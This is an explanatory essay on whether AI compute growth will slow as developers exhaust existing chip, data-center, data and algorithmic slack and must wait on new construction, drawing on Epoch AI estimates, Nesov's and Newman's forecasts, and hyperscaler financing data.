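# When AI progress shifts from using existing slack to waiting on new infrastructure

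## What slack, build-out and lead time mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since the early 2010s, partly because its developers have had more compute every year. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Some of the increase came from new construction, and some came from existing chip factories that made processors for phones and games, and from data centers with room to spare. Developers also used text that was already on the web. How much of AI's growth has depended on such existing resources, and will that growth slow when they run out and developers have to wait for new factories, data centers and power plants?

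Slack is existing capacity or opportunity that developers can turn to AI without building anything new. Build-out is the construction of new chip factories, data centers and power supply. Lead time is the time from a commitment to build or buy something until it works. It varies greatly between inputs. A new chip factory takes years, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates leading developers' compute, assumes a lag of roughly six weeks to six months between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center.

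Taking up slack produces a one-time gain in a resource, which nobody can repeat once the slack is gone. While the slack lasts, a series of such gains can look like a lasting trend, because growth statistics do not show where the growth came from. In his essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), in the newsletter Second Thoughts, Steve Newman gives the World Wide Web as a precedent. He argues that the web spread as fast as it did because offices and homes already had computers, many with modems or network connections for e-mail and services such as AOL. A chart of web users at the time would have looked much the same whether each new user had just bought a computer or had owned one all along. The difference would have mattered only later, when most computer owners were online and each further user needed a new machine.

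### What AI compute consists of

Many of the chips that do the arithmetic are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. Google and Amazon design their own, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. Memory chips hold the model and the data it is working on, and fast networks let thousands of processors share one task. The buildings that house this equipment have to cool it and supply it with electricity.

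None of these parts is of much use without the others. A delivered chip, for example, sits idle until a powered building is ready for it. The input in shortest supply, called the binding constraint, sets the pace regardless of the others, and it can change from year to year. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that leading AI companies feared they had bought too little compute, either because they had underestimated demand or because they had failed to secure energy, chips or data center leases. Peddie (2026), in *Gelsinger says AI economics still fail*, reported that OpenAI's head of compute and a former Intel chief executive argued at a trade conference that year that buying more processors would not fix shortages in power efficiency, memory and networking.

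AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count means little, so analysts use the H100-equivalent, which expresses any set of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the 8-bit operations per second in a chip's specification by the H100's 1,979 trillion. One GB200, a later Nvidia chip, equals 2.53 H100-equivalents, and one Trainium2, from Amazon, equals about two thirds of one. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking, or how much of the peak speed a real training run achieves.

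Electric power is the other common measure, and a power figure should specify whether it means IT power or facility power. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Facility power adds cooling and other losses, and Epoch AI allows for it being 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power. The amount of compute a gigawatt can support also depends on the chips. On Epoch AI's numbers, an H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws 1,453 watts and a GB200 draws 2,090, but a data center with a given power supply gets about three quarters more compute from GB200s than from H100s. Better chips can therefore increase compute when power is scarce, but they still have to be manufactured and installed.

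Here, a developer's compute means the computing power it uses, regardless of who owns the machines. Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google DeepMind receives an allocation from its parent company, and Epoch AI excludes from that allocation the chips that Google rents to others, including Anthropic.

Within one developer, training, experiments and inference compete for the same chips. Training a large model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Researchers need chips for experiments, which are smaller runs that test new methods before a large run is put at risk. Inference, which means serving users, takes more chips as customers and usage increase. Each use is hard to cut, because inference brings in revenue to pay for more compute, experiments lead to methods that use compute more efficiently, and training produces the next model to sell.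 Developers can move chips between uses only within limits. Epoch AI points out that when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model through its own platform, the developer may be unable to move the chips serving that model to research.

### How the growth rates add

Let S stand for the world's installed stock, meaning all AI chips now running in data centers, counted in H100-equivalents. Let *a* be a developer's compute share, the part of that stock which the developer uses. The developer's compute, C, is then

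C = a × S

Suppose the developer gives a fraction *f* of its compute to its largest training run and keeps the run going for a time T. The compute of that run, R, is

R = f × C × T = f × a × S × T

With T in days, R comes out in H100-equivalent-days. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln R = ln f + ln a + ln S + ln T

The growth rate of any quantity is the rate at which its logarithm changes. Writing g( ) for a growth rate, and taking the rate of change of both sides, gives

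g(R) = g(f) + g(a) + g(S) + g(T)

This is true by definition. It is useful for dividing the past growth of training runs among four sources, which will not all grow the same way in the future. It does not forecast how any of them will grow.

A developer's share cannot exceed one, so a share that starts at a₀ can add at most ln(1/a₀) to ln R, however fast it rises. A share that starts at 1/2ⁿ, for example, can double at most *n* times. Over H years, its average contribution to the growth rate is at most ln(1/a₀)/H, which shrinks toward zero as H lengthens. The same reasoning applies to the fraction *f*. The installed stock has no such ceiling and can keep adding to growth for as long as construction continues. Raising the share or *f* is therefore a one-time gain, which adds a fixed amount to ln R, while expanding the stock can sustain growth by adding a further amount every year.

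The practical ceilings on these shares are below one, because other firms need AI chips too, for instance to rank advertisements, and a developer that gave all its compute to a single run would have none left for customers or experiments. The length of a run also has a practical limit, since a run that lasted for years would end up using outdated methods and chips. A single developer can keep gaining share from its rivals after the leading developers' combined share has stopped growing. The combined share is therefore the better guide to the field as a whole, while a single developer's share is more useful for judging the lead it might hold.

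A simple S-shaped curve makes it plain why the ceiling is hard to see from a distance. Suppose that the share grows quickly while it is small and more slowly as less remains to take:

g(a) = k × (1 − a)

where *k* is a constant. When *a* is close to zero, the share grows at almost exactly *k* a year, and on a logarithmic chart its path is a straight line. By the time *a* reaches one half, the growth rate has halved, and near one it vanishes. With *f* and T held steady, the growth of the largest run slides from k + g(S) down to g(S). Anyone who watched R alone in the early years would have measured a steady k + g(S) and had no means of telling the two terms apart. Separating them takes measurements of the share itself, which researchers have only recently begun to publish. The slide need not be gradual, either. A share that kept growing at a constant rate until it hit its ceiling would give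 no sign of the limit beforehand, and growth would drop in a single step.

Growth continues in both cases, but it falls to the rate at which the world adds chips. If that rate rises enough in the meantime, growth in the largest runs may not slow at all. Much of the disagreement over a coming slowdown is about how large g(S) is and whether it can rise.

The installed stock is itself the result of a flow. If factories turn out P H100-equivalents a year, and a fraction *d* of the stock breaks or retires each year, then

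g(S) = P/S − d

If output P stays constant, the growth rate of the stock S therefore falls, because P becomes a smaller fraction of S. For S to grow at a constant rate, P has to grow at that rate too. P is the product of the world's total chip-making capacity, the share of that capacity given to AI, and the computing power that each unit of capacity yields. The AI share, too, cannot exceed one. Some of the growth in S can thus be a one-time gain from factories moving from phone chips to AI chips, and a forecaster who treated all of g(S) as sustained growth would be too optimistic.

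Lead time matters when output has to come from new construction. If demand for compute grows at a rate *g* and a new plant takes *L* years to build, a builder who wants to keep up must commit today to e^(*gL*) times the capacity customers need now. That multiple rises steeply with *L*, and so does the loss if the demand fails to appear. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) forecasts slower AI progress because lead times are lengthening and investors are reluctant to stake enormous sums on uncertain returns.

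### The four reserves

Chip-making capacity is the first reserve of slack. Factories that already make advanced chips for phones, games and ordinary computers can switch more of their output to AI chips, which raises AI chip production without a new factory. Another reserve is existing data centers and chips. It includes empty floor space, unused grid connections, and processors now doing other work, which an AI developer can rent or move to a training run. In the identity, this reserve appears mostly as growth in *a* and *f*.

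The other two, data and algorithmic ideas, lie outside the identity because they affect how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Data is the text, images and code that people had produced before anyone thought of training a model on them. Algorithmic ideas are easy-to-find improvements in method that get more capability from the same chips. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and it can grow even when the number of chips does not.

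These last two reserves refill to some extent, because people write new text every year and a new method can lead to others. The gain from using a reserve is one-time only to the extent that developers use it faster than it refills. For algorithms in particular, nobody knows how much is left.

### From overhang to slack

One form of slack is a "computing overhang", a term Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used in 2012. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) explains that if computers keep getting cheaper while the software for human-like intelligence proves very hard to write, a great deal of cheap hardware will be available when the software finally arrives, and copies of the new system could soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the idea similarly, as hardware that its owners can divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists.

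Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extended the idea of an overhang from hardware to content. A system that reached human level could quickly read the whole internet and become much more capable. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the relevant chapter from the same year, one participant asked why such a system would not have read most of the internet already, while learning to read. The same objection was made about cheap hardware: a project that could gain by buying more of it would have done so earlier. Another comment said that both overhangs had probably been used up and were "anyway one-off events". Later experience supports the objection, since developers of large language models trained on web text, and on ever more chips, while their systems were still far below human level.

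Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) applied the term "overhang", earlier used for imagined future software, to the budgets of existing companies. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute to train. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and as much again on capital equipment, so they could easily have afforded a model a hundred times larger. Text seemed plentiful, since existing books alone held more than a model a thousand times larger would need. Chips were more limited. GPT-3 had taken the equivalent of about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly data center sales, so one project a hundred times larger would have absorbed roughly a full quarter's worth. Several companies attempting it together could have exhausted the supply, and Jones doubted that production could rise much within months. The post thus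 described both slack, in the form of unspent money, and the point at which spending it would run into the lead time of chip production.

The word "overhang" took on more meanings as it spread. LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* ties it to new algorithms that use existing hardware far more efficiently. Stein-Perlman's *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) found researchers using several definitions and advised them to drop the term or define it each time. Stein-Perlman thought the best candidate for a standard meaning was how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) applied a similar meaning to the policy question of whether a limit on training compute would lead to a burst of progress once governments lifted it.

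Here a compute overhang means a stock of existing hardware large enough that a better algorithm could produce a sudden jump in capability. Slack is broader because it also includes text, ideas, and factory lines that have not yet made AI chips. Developers can use it up over a decade, a little faster each year, without a sudden discovery or a jump in capability.

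## The case that slack is running out and growth will slow

Several analysts expect developers to use up most of their slack by about 2030 and their compute to grow more slowly as a result. Newman's essay in Second Thoughts gives the broadest account. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chip makers were already producing close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. Newman also points to the existing stock of digital text and, on the demand side, to office work, most of which had moved from paper to computers and so was ready for automation. This demand also affects the supply of compute, because revenue from customers helps pay for new data centers.

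Newman's evidence that the chip reserve is running low comes mostly from prices and rationing. Rents for four-year-old H100s had been falling but began to rise sharply, and AI providers tightened their usage limits. He also cites a forecast that AI would take 69 percent of the world's memory chip production in 2027. He calls this shortage a "compute crunch". In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla also found that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

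A shortage can also occur while supply is growing as fast as ever, if demand grows faster. Newman reports very fast growth in supply, although his figures are inconsistent. He writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, but his doubling time of seven months implies about 170-fold by May 2026. The lower figure is consistent with Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which puts growth at about 3.3 times a year. Showing that growth will slow therefore requires a measure of how much slack is left.

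### How much of the world's compute the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates what share of the world's installed compute the five best-resourced developers used at the end of 2025. Both the developers' usage and the world total are uncertain.

Among AI developers, OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold shortly before, and uses each chip's power draw to convert gigawatts into H100-equivalents. This gives about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and the rental price of a chip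 gives 1.64 million.

The main source for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate may be biased, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests a lower figure. But cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the smaller bill. An Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

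For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI starts with the chips their parent companies own, subtracts those not yet installed, and estimates each laboratory's share of the rest. That last step involves a lot of guesswork. Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, but some of that half runs DeepMind's models for business customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is simpler to estimate because most of its compute was at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee.

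Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated these estimates in September. The table compares the updated estimates with Epoch AI's estimates for a year earlier, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8× |
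| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0× |
| Sum of central estimates | 1.47 | 6.13 | | 4.2× |

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were installed, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were installed. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta also fall in that case, because more of their parent companies' chips were still waiting to be installed, and the five developers' combined share comes to about 47 percent. The share was therefore probably under half, but higher values for DeepMind and Meta, which the intervals allow, would push it above half.

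The rest of the stock was already in use. Epoch AI lists the likely users as smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly available models, and groups working on recommendation systems or on AI for images, biology and robotics. Long-term contracts cover much of this compute, so a leading developer may have to pay a lot to take it over.

The world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025 while the five developers' compute grew about 4.2 times, which implies that their combined share rose from a little over a quarter to nearly two fifths. The estimates for 2024 are rough, so the size of the rise is uncertain. On these figures, about three quarters of the five developers' logarithmic growth that year came from growth in the world's stock. The other quarter came from their rising share, which is the only one of the two sources that is certain to run out.

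### How long the remaining share could last

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of the world's AI compute fastest. OpenAI's electric power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and because newer chips do more per watt, its compute roughly quadrupled each year. Other forecasts that Epoch AI cites point to another year of roughly fourfold growth for both companies in 2026. The world's stock of compute grew more slowly because the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, raised their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. With better chips, that was enough to triple the stock in 2025 but probably not to quadruple it.

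Epoch AI illustrates the consequence with a simple example. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the stock triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year, so after *t* years it is

a = 0.20 × (4/3)^t

The share doubles when (4/3)^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. A second doubling takes it from the initial 20 percent to 80 percent in just under five years. If the two companies had started at 20 percent at the end of 2025, they would reach 80 percent in late 2030. That starting share is close to Epoch AI's own figure for the two companies, about 18 percent of a stock of 16 million.

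The calculation depends heavily on how fast the world's stock of computing power grows, and newer data suggest slower growth. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock also grows 2.5 times a year and the two companies' computing power still grows four times a year, their share grows 1.6 times a year and rises from 20 to 80 percent in about three years. Epoch AI also saw signs that chip sales were slowing further, but these were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

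Anthropic and OpenAI were still expanding quickly in late 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), reported that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that OpenAI's spending was roughly tripling each year. Compute usually grows faster than spending because chips of a given speed get cheaper.

Part of Anthropic's compute growth in 2026 came from a rival. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal raised Anthropic's compute within weeks, but it didn't increase the combined compute of the five leading developers, because SpaceXAI is also one of them. Epoch AI notes that if several of the five grow quickly at once, the remaining share will run out sooner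 than the two-company example implies.

### Why a large slowdown also depends on spending

If a developer's compute has been quadrupling every year, using up the remaining share would leave it growing only as fast as the world's stock of compute. That would not by itself be a dramatic slowdown. The table compares several possible rates.

| Growth per year | Logarithmic growth rate | Reduction from 4× | Time to grow tenfold |
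|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.39 | none | 20 months |
| 3× | 1.10 | 21% | 25 months |
| 2.5× | 0.92 | 34% | 30 months |
| 1.4× | 0.34 | 76% | 6.8 years |

If growth slows from four times to three times a year, the logarithmic growth rate falls by only about a fifth, and developers would wait five months longer for each tenfold increase. At the more recent rate of 2.5 times a year, the logarithmic rate is about a third lower. Growth would fall toward the bottom row only if the stock itself grew much more slowly, which would happen if spending on new chips and data centers stopped rising.

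Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If raising spending by 70 percent a year is enough to triple the stock each year, quadrupling it would require spending to multiply by about 2.3 each year (1.7 × 4/3). From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $5 trillion in 2029 and $12 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of what the world now produces. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Even tripling the stock each year would take nearly $5 trillion in 2030.

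The hyperscalers have paid for much of the build-out from their own earnings, and that source is running short. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year (summarized in its *AI data centers*). Beyond that point they have to draw on savings, borrow, or raise money from shareholders.

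Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) bases its funding argument on the cost of a single training system, the set of chips a developer uses for its largest run. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The largest systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the newer Blackwell chips in 2026. The speed of these systems rises about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or by a factor of 3.55 a year.

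Most of that growth came from higher spending. Nesov puts the cost of a 2024 system at $4 billion to $5 billion and the cost of the Abilene system at $22 billion to $28 billion, an increase of 2.35 times a year. The same trend leads to $140 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks investors would probably refuse unless AI had become far more capable by then. If the budget stops growing, each new system improves only as fast as chips get cheaper for a given speed, about 1.4 times a year. Repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

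A commenter on the post objected that budgets are only one way to divide up this growth. The commenter split a similar rate of about 3.4 times a year into three factors: 1.35 from computing power per square millimeter of chip, 1.65 from the area of AI chips produced, and 1.5 from the share of those chips used in a single run. Some of the growth in chip area was a one-time gain, because AI was still using only 5 to 10 percent of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and could use more. The growth in the share of chips used in one run was also temporary. After both gains end, the commenter expected growth of about 1.56 times a year, with a factor of 1.3 from new factories adding output and 1.2 from better chips.

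Measured in logarithms, growth would then fall to a bit more than a third of its earlier rate, compared with a little over a quarter in Nesov's calculation. Nesov replied that lower profit margins for chip companies could shorten the 22 years by at most about 2.8. He later allowed for some continued growth in budgets, and the two settled on a growth rate of roughly 1.55 times a year, which puts the second 2,000-fold increase around 2045. They nearly agreed on the size of the slowdown despite disagreeing about its mechanism.

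The forecast applies only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, and AI revenue has grown very quickly since the post. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This growth makes a $140 billion system in 2028 easier to finance, but revenue is still far too low for a developer to buy a $770 billion system in 2030. Developers can also borrow against future revenue, as Anthropic has done on a large scale, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*.

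### How longer lead times could slow spending

Nesov considers how much investors can afford, while Edelman and Ho's 2025 Epoch AI essay on lead times considers how long investors must wait to learn whether an investment was worthwhile. Because returns on AI are so uncertain, Edelman and Ho expect investors to increase spending in stages, checking what each stage earns before paying for the next. They mention that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met with disbelief in early 2024 when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer for evidence at each stage and take longer to commit more money.

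The essay gives these estimates of lead time for different levels of investment by one developer:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
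| Upgrading a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year of lead time. A straight line fitted to the table, using midpoints for the ranges, gives almost exactly that figure. Lead times grow faster for the largest investments, rising by about three years between $3 billion and $300 billion, or a year and a half per tenfold increase. The table's entries are rough, and actual building times vary widely around them.

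Edelman and Ho then apply the rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Without delays, its stock would reach $1 trillion in late 2030, after ln(1000/15) / ln 2.2 = 5.3 years. They estimate that longer lead times would push this back to around 2035.

This delay of five years is longer than the rule seems to imply. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold increases, so at one year each the delay should be about two years, which gives 2032. The essay states that the delays accumulate but does not show the calculation. One possible method does give 2035. Suppose investors wait for each stage to open before they fund the next, so that any added lead time lengthens every later stage too. Let λ be the years of lead time that each tenfold increase adds. Growth of 2.2 times is 0.34 of a tenfold increase, so each stage makes the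 following ones longer by 0.34λ years. After *n* stages, each of which originally took one year, the total time is approximately

T = n + 0.34 × λ × n²/2

With *n* = 5.3 and λ = 1, T is about ten years, which leads to 2035.

The result depends heavily on λ, which the essay uses inconsistently. Near the end, Edelman and Ho say lead times might rise by "4 months instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase, but their main estimate was a year, not eight months. At eight months, the delay is 1.2 years by simple addition and 3.2 years if delays accumulate. At four months, the corresponding delays are 0.6 and 1.6 years.

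Developers' behavior since then fits the shorter delays better. OpenAI planned for more than 10 gigawatts in 2027 without waiting to see what its 1.9 gigawatts would earn. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, so its spending sped up when, according to the model, it should have slowed. This doesn't refute the model, because OpenAI and Anthropic could still rent capacity that other companies had already built or ordered, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1. Longer lead times should matter more once less finished capacity is available, so Epoch AI's two arguments complement each other.

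Edelman and Ho also list reasons they could be wrong. Better tests of AI's economic value might let investors judge that value before a project opens. Builders can work much faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have all the funding. Developers could also keep increasing the compute of their largest training runs about fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the compute they already have. Edelman and Ho still think lead times will lengthen enough to cause a slowdown, though they are more confident that growth will slow than they are about how much.

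### How gradual the slowdown would be

None of these authors predicts that progress will halt. Newman thinks the compute crunch may slow progress but that new chip factories and better algorithms will keep it going. Newman also thinks AI may make up for some of the lost slack by helping to design chips and run research. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Developers could still train new models on a fixed amount of compute, and the world's stock of it would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

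The last point follows from the difference between a stock and a flow. Suppose the stock of computing power has been tripling every year, so that two thirds of it is less than a year old. Spending then stops growing, while chips continue to improve by 1.4 times a year for the same money. Ignoring chips that break or retire, the stock still grows 1.9 times in the first year, 1.7 times in the second and 1.6 times in the third, and its annual growth gets close to 1.4 times only after several more years. Growth in Nesov's training systems slows at once because he compares each new system with the one before it, whereas a developer can add new chips to those it already has.

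Nesov does not particularly expect the slowdown he describes, but he can't rule it out. It requires budgets to stop growing and new training methods to disappoint. Progress in capabilities would also slow later than growth in compute. A commenter on his post pointed out that companies need time to learn how to use much larger training runs, and that researchers would keep finding better algorithms for a while with the compute they had. If growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter expected progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

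## The case that faster building or better software will prevent a slowdown

Some people who doubt that AI progress will slow expect investors and engineers to keep increasing the supply of compute, as they have done despite earlier warnings. Others expect better algorithms to get so much more out of installed chips that progress could speed up even if construction stopped.

### An early forecast of a slowdown

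Researchers at OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), forecast that this trend would break within two to three years, if it had not done so already. They expected the obstacles to be cost, chip supply, and congestion when thousands of processors exchange results.

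Their cost estimate used Google's cloud price of about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, which is a day's work for a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations per second. If the trend continued, the largest model would cost about $13 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson. By June 2026 it would cost more than the United States produces in a year. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. The largest model would also need every GPU in every data center for three years by the end of 2025.

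The trend did break. OpenAI's GPT-4, trained in 2022, used about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute, less than a quarter of what the trend implied for the end of 2021 and about half of what Lohn and Musser had guessed for a model of that name. By 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, a little over half the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale.

Their broader expectation was less accurate. They expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and they doubted that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as physicists had spent on finding the Higgs boson. The largest training systems of 2026 cost more than that to build, although each can train several models. Lohn and Musser also compared AI spending to the Apollo program, which would cost about $450 billion a year if scaled to the modern US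 economy. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street analysts expected AI capital spending of about $730 billion in 2026. Lohn and Musser were right that the old rate could not last, but they greatly underestimated what investors would pay. Nesov could be making the same mistake in judging that investors would refuse to buy a $770 billion training system in 2030.

### Whether scaling could last until 2030

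In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power, at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, with training spread across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
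| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency, the unavoidable delay in each training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible, and that power would likely be the first limit, followed by chips.

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. With the same methods, a run 5,000 times larger would need 135 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut this by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by a factor of two, and longer training runs by a factor of three, bringing the requirement to about 6 gigawatts. The last two savings are largely one-time gains. Developers can lower precision only so far, and Epoch AI thought runs longer than a year were unlikely because methods improve too quickly. Without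 those two savings, the run would need about 34 gigawatts.

Power plans have since moved faster than Epoch AI assumed. It expected US data centers to have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030, with a third of that, 10 gigawatts, going to the best-supplied company. OpenAI now plans to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027. But Epoch AI assumed a company might devote 80 percent of its capacity to a single training run, which looks less likely now that paying customers use so much compute. It also did not predict whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Edelman and Ho considered that question for Epoch AI a year later and forecast a slowdown.

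### How much investment could pay off

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, estimates how much investment would be worthwhile. In the model's feedback loop, investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the work in the economy, so output rises, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Expanding chip factories and other capital very quickly costs extra, as it does in reality.

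In one simulation, the best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. Epoch AI compared this with the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centers. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the hosts reacted with disbelief to its default scenario, in which the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027.

These results assume a planner who knows what AI will be able to do, and no investor in 2025 knew that. Users can add uncertainty about the returns, which tends to lower investment, or have the planner ignore some of research's benefits to others. GATE also omits any limit on training data. Epoch AI accepts that the model must be missing some bottlenecks, but worries that adding them until the results look normal would mean choosing the answer in advance. The model supports the claim that if more compute lets AI take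 over most work, far more spending than today's would pay off, and limits based on past technology budgets are too low.

### How companies pay for the build-out

The five largest cloud companies' combined capital spending was on track to overtake their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI based that date on regulatory filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Over that period, capital spending grew about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data move the date by about a quarter. Oracle's capital spending had already overtaken its cash flow, and Amazon's was about to. Alphabet's would follow in early 2027, Meta's later that year, and Microsoft's in 2028.

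If both trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow by 38 percent one year after the crossing and by 91 percent after two years. At that point, the companies would need savings or outside money for nearly half of their spending. They are already raising outside money. The Decoder reported that Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon had sold bonds, and FactSet (2026) found all five turning to debt, share sales and large leases. All five remained profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life.

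AI developers have far less cash, but Anthropic's experience suggests they can still borrow. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected to the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans, and if it stops paying, the lenders can claim the machines as collateral. Broadcom, which benefits from the sale, has agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while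 the other $4.5 billion, which isn't guaranteed, pays 8.5 percent. Part of the difference is because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the debt carries 7.75 percent interest even with Google's support. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are allowing for construction delays and the limits of Google's guarantee.

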